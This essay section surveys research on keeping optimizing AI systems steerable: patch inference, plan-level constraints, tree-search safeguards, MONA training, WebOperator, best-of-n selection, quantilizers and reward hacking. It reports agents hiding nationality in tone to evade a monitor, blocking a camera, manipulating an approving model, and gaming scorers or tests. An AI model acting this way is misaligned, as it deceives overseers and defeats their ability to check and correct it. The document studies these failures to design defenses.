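Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed having the AI work out what a series of patches is meant to prevent. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after blue vases are forbidden too. Armstrong would have the robot treat these rules as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases of any color. More ambitiously, he hoped that a varied enough set of patches might let an AI infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children.

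One critic found the original problem unrealistic because a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the others. Another argued that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and that a rule about all vases is simpler than a rule about white ones. But the simplest explanation is not always the one the overseer intends. If a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any account of what that person values. Armstrong asked whether an AI could learn the general rules without also learning to manipulate people.

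In the cloud example, an agent that has seen the engineer reject both the one-day and the two-day plans might infer that she wants to be able to recover old files, or only that she dislikes short retention periods. If it makes the second inference, it could still leave the largest database out of the backups. Experiments on how agents respond to refusals can show which kind of inference they tend to make.

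### Agents that judge the plan as well as its outcome

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that a capable agent need not care only about outcomes. He proposes an AI that assesses each candidate plan in two ways. An AI that makes paperclips would assess how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It would then combine the two assessments and choose a plan that does well on both.

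The second idea describes the whole course of a plan, so ranking final states cannot replace it. An AI that cared only about humans being in control at the end could take control now and hand it back much later. Byrnes adds that a plan to remove the AI's own corrigibility, or build an incorrigible successor, would score very badly on human control, so the AI wouldn't choose it. In this design, comparing plans helps the overseer because the AI applies the constraint to each plan before acting.

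A commenter objected that an AI that prefers histories in which pressing the off switch and shutting down go together may satisfy that preference by making sure nobody presses the switch. People want it to be true that trying to turn the AI off would cause it to turn off. Byrnes replied that the second assessment could also give lower scores to plans that manipulate people.

He considers it an open question how an AI would learn these concepts reliably and what it should do in unfamiliar situations where they break down. He suggests that it could rate such plans lower or ask a person for clarification. He also accepts that an AI with a second concern will be less effective than one that cares only about results, though he says in the essay's comments that it could be "only modestly less powerful".

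If the AI combines the two assessments in a weighted average, a large enough saving on the cloud bill could make up for a poor score on keeping backups usable. A minimum standard would prevent that trade, but the agent could still look for plans that meet the standard as the scorer measures it without keeping the backups usable. Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties for any AI that pursues long-term results under constraints, even one with excellent moral principles.

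He nevertheless expects constraints on actions to tolerate more error than goals do. An agent that checks whether an action follows its instructions is doing something like recognizing pictures of cats, which a model can do well even if its concept of a cat is slightly odd. An agent that maximizes a goal is doing something more like creating the most catlike picture possible, where small oddities in the concept can have large effects. The engineer's agent would be closer to the first case if it checked a few ordinary plans against her instructions. If it generated thousands of plans and kept the cheapest one that passed the check, its search would favor plans that passed by mistake.

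## The case that it depends on who chooses and how hard the system optimizes

The third position starts from the difference between checking a few ordinary plans and picking the highest-scoring of thousands. It holds that steerability depends on who chooses the plan, how hard the system optimizes, and whether the choice comes before the system acts. On this view, Drexler and Yudkowsky are describing different systems, and a developer can turn one kind into the other by changing the design, usually with some loss of capability.

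### A dangerous system made of safe parts

The tree-search system in *paying the corrigibility tax* is a useful example because its author first designed it to be dangerous and then tried to make it controllable. The original version comes from an earlier essay, *Steering systems* (2023), and has four parts:

- The action set contains everything the system can do at the start. In the essay, these are the commands of a program that controls a web browser.
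- The world modeler takes a situation and an action, and predicts the resulting situation and the actions that will then be available.
- The evaluation function gives each situation a score. It can be a trained model, a formula or a person.
- The pruning rule picks the actions worth exploring from each situation, and decides whether to execute each one or only predict its result.

A few lines of code connect the parts. The program takes promising actions from the pruning rule, finds out where each one leads, scores the result and repeats from there. It stops searching when a situation scores above a target. For the cloud bill, the actions would be the settings in the provider's control panel, and the score could be the monthly savings. The pruning rule could be a language model that lists ten ways to save money and the first step of each.

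None of these parts pursues a goal by itself. A language model that lists ten plans hasn't acted on any of them, and a world modeler only makes predictions. The system pursues a goal because of the code that connects them, so proving that each part is safe doesn't prove that the whole system is. A single developer can write that code, whereas training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers. The system can also become dangerous suddenly. If someone installs a better world modeler, allows more computing time or supplies a bad evaluation function, the same code will search further or search for the wrong thing, even though no part has learned to deceive anyone.

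Drexler's open agency has similar parts, but in this design the code goes straight from scoring to action.

How alarming this is depends on how hard it is to find catastrophic strategies, such as ones that use computer viruses or deception. The author expects them to be only slightly beyond what people can already devise, but knows that others don't share this intuition. If these strategies are much harder to find, a system like this could do useful work for a long time before it found one.

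### Executing actions or predicting their results

The sample code in *Steering systems* executes actions as it searches. The paper describes this as optional but helpful, because a world modeler that never observes real results may drift away from reality. As with the shorter backup schedule, the engineer may be too late to reject an action the system has already tried. The branches can also interfere with one another. For example, one might shrink a machine while another measures how busy it is.

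A search that only predicts is safer, but the engineer must then judge plans by their forecast results. If the world modeler tracks bills and settings but not the damaged files that people need to restore, the one-day backup plan will look harmless. Better forecasts would help with this and let the company avoid experimenting on its live systems. But they would also let the system search much deeper without acting, which would increase the selection pressure.

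### Where an overseer can intervene

*paying the corrigibility tax* takes Yudkowsky's list of principles for corrigible systems and looks for ways to build each one into the design. Several of the resulting methods let people influence the search while it is running.

People can check the scores at random or at chosen points in the tree. They see the predicted situation and its automatic score, and can change the score or suspend the search. Random checks miss most plans unless they are frequent. If people check each situation with 5% probability, the chance that anyone looks at any part of a five-step plan is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A check just before the first real change to a setting would cover every plan that gets that far.

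The system can also have the option, at every point, of asking the operators for advice and pausing the rest of the search until they answer. A system that scores only savings has little reason to ask, so the author suggests scoring situations higher if the system reached them with the operators' help, perhaps only to break ties. A tiebreaker would not be enough for the cloud bill, because the one-day plan, which doesn't involve asking anyone, saves more than the archive plan.

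Another option is to have a separate model compare each plan with a list of allowed domains and reject any plan that strays outside them. The author also considers limiting how far the predicted situation may differ from the current one. A commenter pointed out that this kind of limit could miss small changes that greatly expand what the system can do next. For example, a system with a browser could write a program in an online code editor, which changes a few kilobytes on a server, and running that program would then be a new action available to the system.

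The last of these measures reduces the selection pressure. The evaluation function becomes close to pass or fail, the search must find several sufficiently different outcomes that pass, and the system picks one at random before it executes anything. Quantilizers formalize a similar idea mathematically. If all three cloud plans reach the 20% target, a system that maximizes savings will always choose the one-day plan, while one that picks at random will choose it a third of the time. That is an improvement, but the engineer still needs a check that removes the bad plan from the list.

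The author leaves some principles as exercises for the reader, including the requirement that people can switch the system off. The design therefore covers choosing and constraining plans more fully than stopping one that is under way.

### The corrigibility tax

The author concludes that adding corrigibility to practical systems might be straightforward but would make them much less capable, a loss called the corrigibility tax. Part of the loss is speed, because the search has to wait whenever it consults a person. A pass-or-fail evaluation function also limits the system to tasks whose outcomes people can specify concretely in advance. A ban on modeling other minds in detail may reduce capability the most, since it could rule out the most capable general models. Building in corrigibility would also take longer, so a developer who skipped it could finish first.

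The author thinks these safeguards may be worth the lost performance because a system slightly more capable than people would be enough for most purposes. The author expects the safeguards to break down at much higher levels of capability. Nobody has built the system, so the size of the performance loss is a guess.

The design also assumes that no component has goals of its own. In *Steering systems*, this assumption strengthened the argument, because the whole could be dangerous even if every part was harmless. In the later essay, the author expects the safeguards to fail if the assumption is false. For example, people who check scores see only the plans that the pruning rule kept, so a pruning model with its own preferences could leave out any plan it disliked, and they would find nothing wrong with the rest.

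### Rewarding each step for where it seems to lead

Another principle the author leaves as an exercise is myopia, or working on subtasks whose effects are short-term. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) develop a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, based on a version of this idea. It modifies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many courses of action and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn reward. Reinforcement learning is itself a search through alternatives, and the agent keeps what the search found.

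In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA favors the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because later rewards don't count. The approval is not, because the overseer looks ahead. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer can see.

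Suppose a cloud agent loosens the test that checks whether backups are usable, and a week later cuts the backups. Under ordinary training, the eventual savings would reinforce both steps. Under MONA, loosening the test would earn reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an idealized MONA agent has no incentive to influence any situation or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of that step.

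The researchers tested the method on made-up loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized each application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A second model monitored the summaries and reduced the reward for any reference to the applicant's nationality. They built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

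With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored far above 0.4, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as sound. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the margin was extremely low. Swapping nationalities across the applications made the agent's score drop sharply. An agent trained with MONA on the same rewards scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities barely changed its score.

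In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still conveyed it through tone, so the penalty was not why the agent hid nationality. The researchers suspect that the original model was already reluctant to mention it.

This is good evidence for the third position, although the task had only two steps. The model and the rewards were the same in both cases, and the outcome depended on whether the reward for a decision could shape the summary that came before it.

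The source of the approval mattered just as much. In another version, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer rather than how it turns out. Better forecasts can undermine this kind of approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

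A simpler experiment varied how far ahead the agent optimized. On a small grid, the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. When the overseer's approval was accurate and the agent optimized only one step ahead, it pushed in a single box, as the researchers intended. The further ahead it optimized, the more often it blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, so a less accurate overseer leaves a smaller range of steps over which the agent can succeed without cheating.

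### The price of approval

Almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA earns less reward than one trained to maximize reward. In the loan experiment, the extra reward came from discrimination that the overseer was trying to prevent, so earning less was not a real drawback. In another experiment, agents wrote their own tests before writing code. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

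The method's main drawback is that it excludes excellent strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend the method for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring. They present the method as an option for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

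MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. An agent can shorten how long backups are kept by changing one setting, so the company would rely entirely on the overseer to disapprove of the change. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent might still reason its way to a step that commits it to a harmful course later, even though training gives it no incentive to do so.

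A commenter on the post worried that training would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. The reply was that a weak agent would probably be somewhat inefficient, occasionally clicking a wrong link, but not useless. The overseer could also safely see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple mistakes.

### A web agent that puts off irreversible actions

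*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree-search agent for websites, where actions are often impossible to undo. On each new page, a language model proposes up to three actions from differently worded prompts. A model then scores them against a checklist of subgoals without executing them. The agent keeps a short list of untried actions from all the pages it has visited and normally tries the safe ones first.

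The agent checks for destructive actions, meaning those that permanently change something on the site or in the browser, both before and after it acts. Beforehand, a simple rule flags clicking most buttons and pressing Enter in a form as risky, but not clicking links or buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". Afterwards, the agent examines the requests that the browser sent. A request that only retrieves data is usually harmless, but one that submits, replaces or deletes data probably changed something. In that case, the agent discards its record of earlier pages, which may no longer be accurate, and starts a new search tree from the current page.

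The agent backtracks when its next action belongs to an earlier page. It opens a second browser tab, goes to the nearest address from which it can reach that page, and repeats the remaining steps. At each step, it compares the page with a stored copy. If they don't match, it closes the new tab and tries a different action, leaving the original tab as it was. About 40% of the tasks it completed required at least one backtrack.

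With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Its success rate rose from 24.4% with 5 search steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. On a subset of 155 tasks, Dihan and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions, no tree search | 54.8% |
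| With basic tree search | 51.6% |
| With detection of destructive actions and faster backtracking | 51.6% |
| With rules for which action to try next | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a second tab | 60.0% |

These differences are small, since five tasks account for the drop with basic tree search. Still, the agent did better with rules that put off destructive actions than without them, which is the opposite of a corrigibility tax. An agent that needs to return to earlier pages has its own reason to avoid irreversible changes. This also benefits the overseer, but only while the agent expects to go back.

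WebOperator delays destructive actions but doesn't ask permission to take them. In the cloud task, the agent would eventually save a one-day backup setting if that was the best step left. Dihan and colleagues mention human help only for when a site displays a test to keep out bots. A developer could send every flagged action to a person for approval, but only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive. The person would see mostly false alarms and might start approving actions without looking. A more precise detector would raise fewer false alarms but, as Dihan and colleagues note, would probably take more computing.

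### What would refute this position

The third position would be wrong if search defeated every practical form of oversight. Harmful plans would keep getting past human checks, limits on allowed domains and step-by-step approval, and any restriction strong enough to stop them would leave the system no more useful than one that didn't search. Who chose would then matter little, and Yudkowsky's view would be right in practice. There are signs of this for particular safeguards. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking during training, found that some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. The loan agent also got past its monitor, but changing how the same rewards shaped its training solved the problem.

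This view would also be wrong if strong search were harmless even with a poor scorer and nobody watching, since the chooser and the selection pressure would then not matter. The camera experiment is evidence against that, at least for a simple program.

The claim that "it depends" fits almost any result unless its defenders make predictions in advance. One test would be to give the same agent the same tasks with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidate plans, and to compare choosing by a crude score, by a trained judge and by a person with a fixed amount of time. If the third position is right, violations should rise quickly with the number of candidates under the crude score, and much more slowly under a careful chooser who sees the plans before the agent acts. If violations rose equally fast under all three, that would be strong evidence against the position.

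## What choosing the best of many candidates does to an imperfect judge

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n plans. On average, each added candidate raises the winning score. Whether the winning plan also gets better depends on which plans the scorer ranks at the very top.

### How far selection shifts the outcome

Rank every plan that the proposer might write by its score, and let u be a plan's position in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If scores are continuous, so that no two plans tie, a single plan is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n independent plans falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's position,

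n·uⁿ⁻¹,

and the average position is n/(n + 1). The best of 4 plans is on average at the 80th percentile, the best of 64 at about the 98th, and the best of 1,000 at the 99.9th.

The usual measure of selection pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, compare how likely each plan is to win with how likely the proposer is to write it in a single attempt, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the plans that win. The result is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as the winners become less typical of what the proposer ordinarily writes. For best-of-n, the ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹ and the average of log u among winners is −1/n, so

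KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 4 candidates, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000. Going from 64 to 1,000 candidates takes almost 16 times as much computing but adds less than 3 nats.

These formulas hold whatever the scorer measures, whether it judges plans perfectly or just prefers those with long titles. The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, which provides a modest safeguard. Choosing the best of ten plans can make any particular plan at most ten times as likely as before, however misleading its score.

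### A scorer that is wrong about one plan in a thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the plans a proposer writes are good, 94.9% are mediocre and 0.1% mislead the scorer. The scorer correctly ranks every good plan above every mediocre one, but it ranks the misleading plans above everything else. For the cloud bill, a misleading plan might skimp on backups, which the scorer would count only as savings.

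The winner is good if none of the n candidates is misleading and at least one is good. The chance that none is misleading is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that all are mediocre is 0.949ⁿ, so the chance of ending up with a good plan is

0.999ⁿ − 0.949ⁿ.

The chance that the chosen plan is good is 5% with a single plan and 40% with the best of 10. It peaks near 91% at 77 candidates, then falls to 37% at 1,000, where the winner is misleading 63% of the time. The scorer and the proposer don't change as the batch grows. A larger batch is more likely to contain one of the rare plans that the scorer greatly overrates, and a single such plan is chosen over all the good ones.

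If e is the share of misleading plans and g the share of good ones, write a = 1 − e and b = 1 − e − g. The peak is then at

n = log(log b / log a) / log(a / b).

With 5% good plans, the error rate moves the peak as follows:

| Share of misleading plans | Best number of candidates | Chance of a good plan at that number | Chance of a good plan with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 26% | almost 0 |
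| 1% | 35 | 59% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 77 | 91% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 122 | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the scorer's error rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, raises the best number of candidates only from 77 to 122. The greater benefit is that generating too many candidates does much less damage.

The chance of getting a good plan also doesn't account for how much harm a misleading one does. With 77 candidates, the winner is misleading 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single plan. If a misleading plan does ten times as much harm as a good plan does good, and mediocre plans do neither, the best number of candidates falls to 30. If it does fifty times as much harm, selecting by this score doesn't help at all. Permanently losing files could easily cost a company fifty times what it saves on cloud computing.

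### The winner's curse and Goodhart's law

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction. The highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth, and so pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the plan with the highest score is likely to have been scored too high.

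This alone doesn't make a large n harmful. Suppose each score is the plan's true value plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what to expect from a plan whose score is s points above average. Its true value is above average by

s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

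If the judge's errors vary as much as the plans' true values, then on average half of the winning plan's lead in score is real. The highest-scoring of 4 plans is then 0.73 standard deviations better than the average plan, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is 2.29 standard deviations better. The lead in score is twice as large in both cases, so the winner is usually worse than its score indicates, but adding candidates still leads to a better plan on average.

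For true value to fall, something else has to go wrong. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Gao and colleagues use a classification with four versions:

- **Regressional:** random errors inflate the winning score, as in the calculation above.
- **Extremal:** the link between score and value breaks down at extreme scores. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a scorer may give its highest marks to answers that are far too long.
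- **Causal:** the score depends on something that accompanies value but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** the system that produces the candidates actively manipulates the scorer.

The misleading plans in the worked example are an extremal case. A proposer that writes plans more or less at random will eventually write one that the scorer badly overrates, even if nobody intends this to happen.

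### Measurements with language models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how true value changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. A reward model is a language model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. This one had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and treated the large model's score as the true value.

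Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in true value over an unselected answer closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β, beyond which selecting is worse than taking the first answer. The researchers found this formula with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, where its predictions held up. They think extremal failures are mostly responsible for β, the term that makes true value fall.

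Larger scorers and more training data both helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. The gap between score and true value was almost the same for both proposers, so selecting among the larger one's answers did not exploit the scorer's errors more. This is mildly reassuring about stronger proposers, but the comparison covered only two sizes of a GPT-3 model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

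In the same study, reinforcement learning had to move the model much further than best-of-n did, measured in nats of KL divergence, to produce similar gains and losses. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how much selection a scorer can support given the data behind it. In their mathematical model, people or machines make M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the system may move K nats from the proposer's distribution. The gain in true value is then at most

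σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true values and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With few candidates, more selection raises it, but with many candidates only more data can. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks selecting for the scorer's errors.

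More data raises this limit slowly. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true values, and the scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. For each scorer, they tried up to 8,192 candidates on 128 prompts and recorded the highest true value that best-of-n reached. These peaks followed √log M closely, but log M fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

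The mathematical model is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the true values of different answers as independent. A comparison then gives no information about other answers, whereas a trained scorer can generalize. Both sets of experiments used a model's score as the true value and selected single answers rather than plans for an agent to carry out. They show that the rise and fall is real and fairly regular, but the engineer cannot use their numbers to decide how many cloud plans to generate.

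### Whether true value has to fall

According to Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, true value either keeps moving in one direction as the number of candidates, n, grows or changes direction exactly once. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not imply that true value must fall.

The theorem assumes that true value is bounded and that a larger n always shifts the odds toward the higher-scoring of any two answers. To simplify the analysis, the researchers replace each score with its percentile, u, which leaves the winner unchanged. Best-of-n meets the second condition because raising the number of candidates from n₁ to n₂ multiplies the density at u by (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u.

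They distinguish four patterns:

- **Monotonic improvement:** more candidates always help.
- **Reward hacking:** true value rises, then falls.
- **Reward grokking:** true value falls, then rises.
- **Immediate decline:** any selection makes the result worse.

With very many candidates, only the top of the ranking matters. Extra candidates keep helping if true value still increases with score among the highest-scoring plans, but they eventually do harm if true value decreases there, even if the scorer ranks all the other plans perfectly.

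The limit of one turning point also needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. It holds if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the worked example. But suppose plans are good only if they score between the 80th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th. The chance of choosing a good plan is then 27% with 7 candidates, 5% with 50 and 54% with 1,000, and it later falls again. A developer who sees results getting worse at 50 candidates therefore can't be sure that they will keep getting worse without knowing that the condition is met.

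Khalaf and colleagues trained small scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied each scorer to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Wrong labels and smaller training sets both made reward hacking more pronounced. In some runs true value fell from the start, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising when the number of candidates was large.

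### Choosing how hard to select

One remedy is to stop adding candidates when the true value of the chosen answer peaks. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds this point from a sample of answers with both scores and true values. In the worked example, it would be about 77 candidates.

HedgeTune can also adjust a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the candidate's score. The choice is random when λ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows, so a developer can reduce the selection pressure by lowering λ instead of shrinking the batch. In the worked example, with a very large batch and scores expressed as positions from 0 to 1, the best λ is about 79. This setting gives a good plan about 91% of the time, the same as choosing the best of 77.

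Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post, using a scorer that was right except among the top-ranked summaries, where they reversed its ranking. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, the softer method with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. With the trained scorers, the softer method kept true value close to its peak as n increased. Where selection did harm from the start, the right setting was to choose at random.

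Tuning requires knowing the true value of each plan in the calibration sample, and the sample can easily miss rare errors. If one plan in a thousand is misleading, a sample of 100 plans has a 90% chance of containing none. An engineer who examined only those plans would conclude that more candidates always help. She would need to generate about 3,000 plans for a 95% chance of including at least one misleading plan. Misleading plans do damage because they score highly, so she could study just the few with the highest scores.

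### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, rather than trying to find the best plan. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's post about the proposal, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them.

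A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

Choosing from the top 10% therefore raises expected harm at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. The limit holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to define harm in advance. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with n in place of 1/q, but Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any method that limits harm in this way.

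The worked example shows the difference:

| Method | Good plan | Misleading plan | Mediocre plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Best of 10 | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| Random choice from top 10% | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Best of 77 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Random choice from top 5.1% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Random choice from top 1% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Best of 1,000 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |
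| Random choice from top 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Choosing at random from the top 10% of plans carries the same risk as choosing the best of 10, but finds a good plan more often. For example, the agent could write 1,000 plans and pick one of the top 100 at random. Reducing the share to 5.1% does better still, but to choose that figure a developer would have to know how common good and misleading plans are. If the share is too small, misleading plans will dominate the top group too.

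A pass-or-fail scorer, like the one in the tree-search design, can have the same effect when misleading plans outnumber good ones. If good and misleading plans all pass and the system picks a passing plan at random, the result is good 98% of the time, and generating more plans doesn't make it worse. But that high rate depends on good plans being much more common than misleading ones. On a hard task, where perhaps 0.01% of plans are good and 0.1% are misleading, a random passing plan is good only 9% of the time.

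The guarantee also depends on a safe base distribution. If a proposer writes harmful plans a third of the time, as in the original list of three cloud plans, a guarantee that expected harm will rise no more than tenfold is worthless. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. If an agent chooses each step of a ten-step task from the top 10%, it could make a particular sequence of steps up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

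In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) separates what the score measures from everything it omits. If the omitted part can do unlimited harm but only limited good, quantilizing has the best guaranteed result. If the harm is limited but the good is not, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the score has a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

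Carey also tested quantilizers in three video games and physics simulations with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored higher the further it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, limited the damage from the flawed scores and did better than the maximizing agents in all three environments. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than an agent that imitated all of them. In the other two environments, quantilizers did somewhat worse than agents that imitated all the demonstrations. One of those was a pinball game, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

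### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep best-of-n but lower the scores of unusual candidates, on the theory that a scorer is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers from the proposer. The network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones. The adjusted score is

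score − λ × (prediction error)².

Yu and colleagues use this kind of prediction error as a penalty, whereas some earlier reinforcement-learning agents used it as a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question in three sets of reasoning problems. They trained the predictor only on answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached, followed by its accuracy with 512 candidates:

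| Problems | Score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, evidently because the scorer was so unreliable there that using it made the results worse.

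In one GSM8K example, the answer the scorer ranked first out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Only the correct answer followed the required format, so part of the improvement probably comes from favoring that format.

The predictor needs typical prompts, answers from the proposer and access to the scorer's internal representations, but no true values. Without true values, it is harder to choose λ, the weight of the penalty. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1. Weights of 0.6 to 0.8 gave over 80% accuracy with 512 candidates, while 0.2 gave 72.5%, barely better than no penalty. The best weight depends on how unreliable the scorer is, which a developer may not know.

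In the worked example, a penalty that caught nine of every ten misleading plans would raise the chance of choosing a good plan from 37% to 90% when there are 1,000 candidates. Even if the penalty also wrongly rejected half of the good plans, that figure would barely change, because plenty of good plans would remain. With only 10 candidates, wrongly rejecting half of the good plans would cut the chance of choosing one from 40% to 22%.

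A penalty on unfamiliar plans cannot catch a misleading plan that looks ordinary. The one-day backup plan is simple, and a proposer might suggest it often, so the penalty could leave its score almost unchanged.

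## Whether longer search leads coding agents to exploit their tests

Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, so the proposer never learns from the scores, whereas a coding agent usually runs the tests, sees which ones failed and revises its program. It sometimes does this dozens of times, and each version can fit the tests more closely than the last. Developers increasingly depend on those tests, because agents now write more code than anyone can read. If long searches tend to produce programs that pass the tests without doing the job, developers lose much of their control over what an agent builds.

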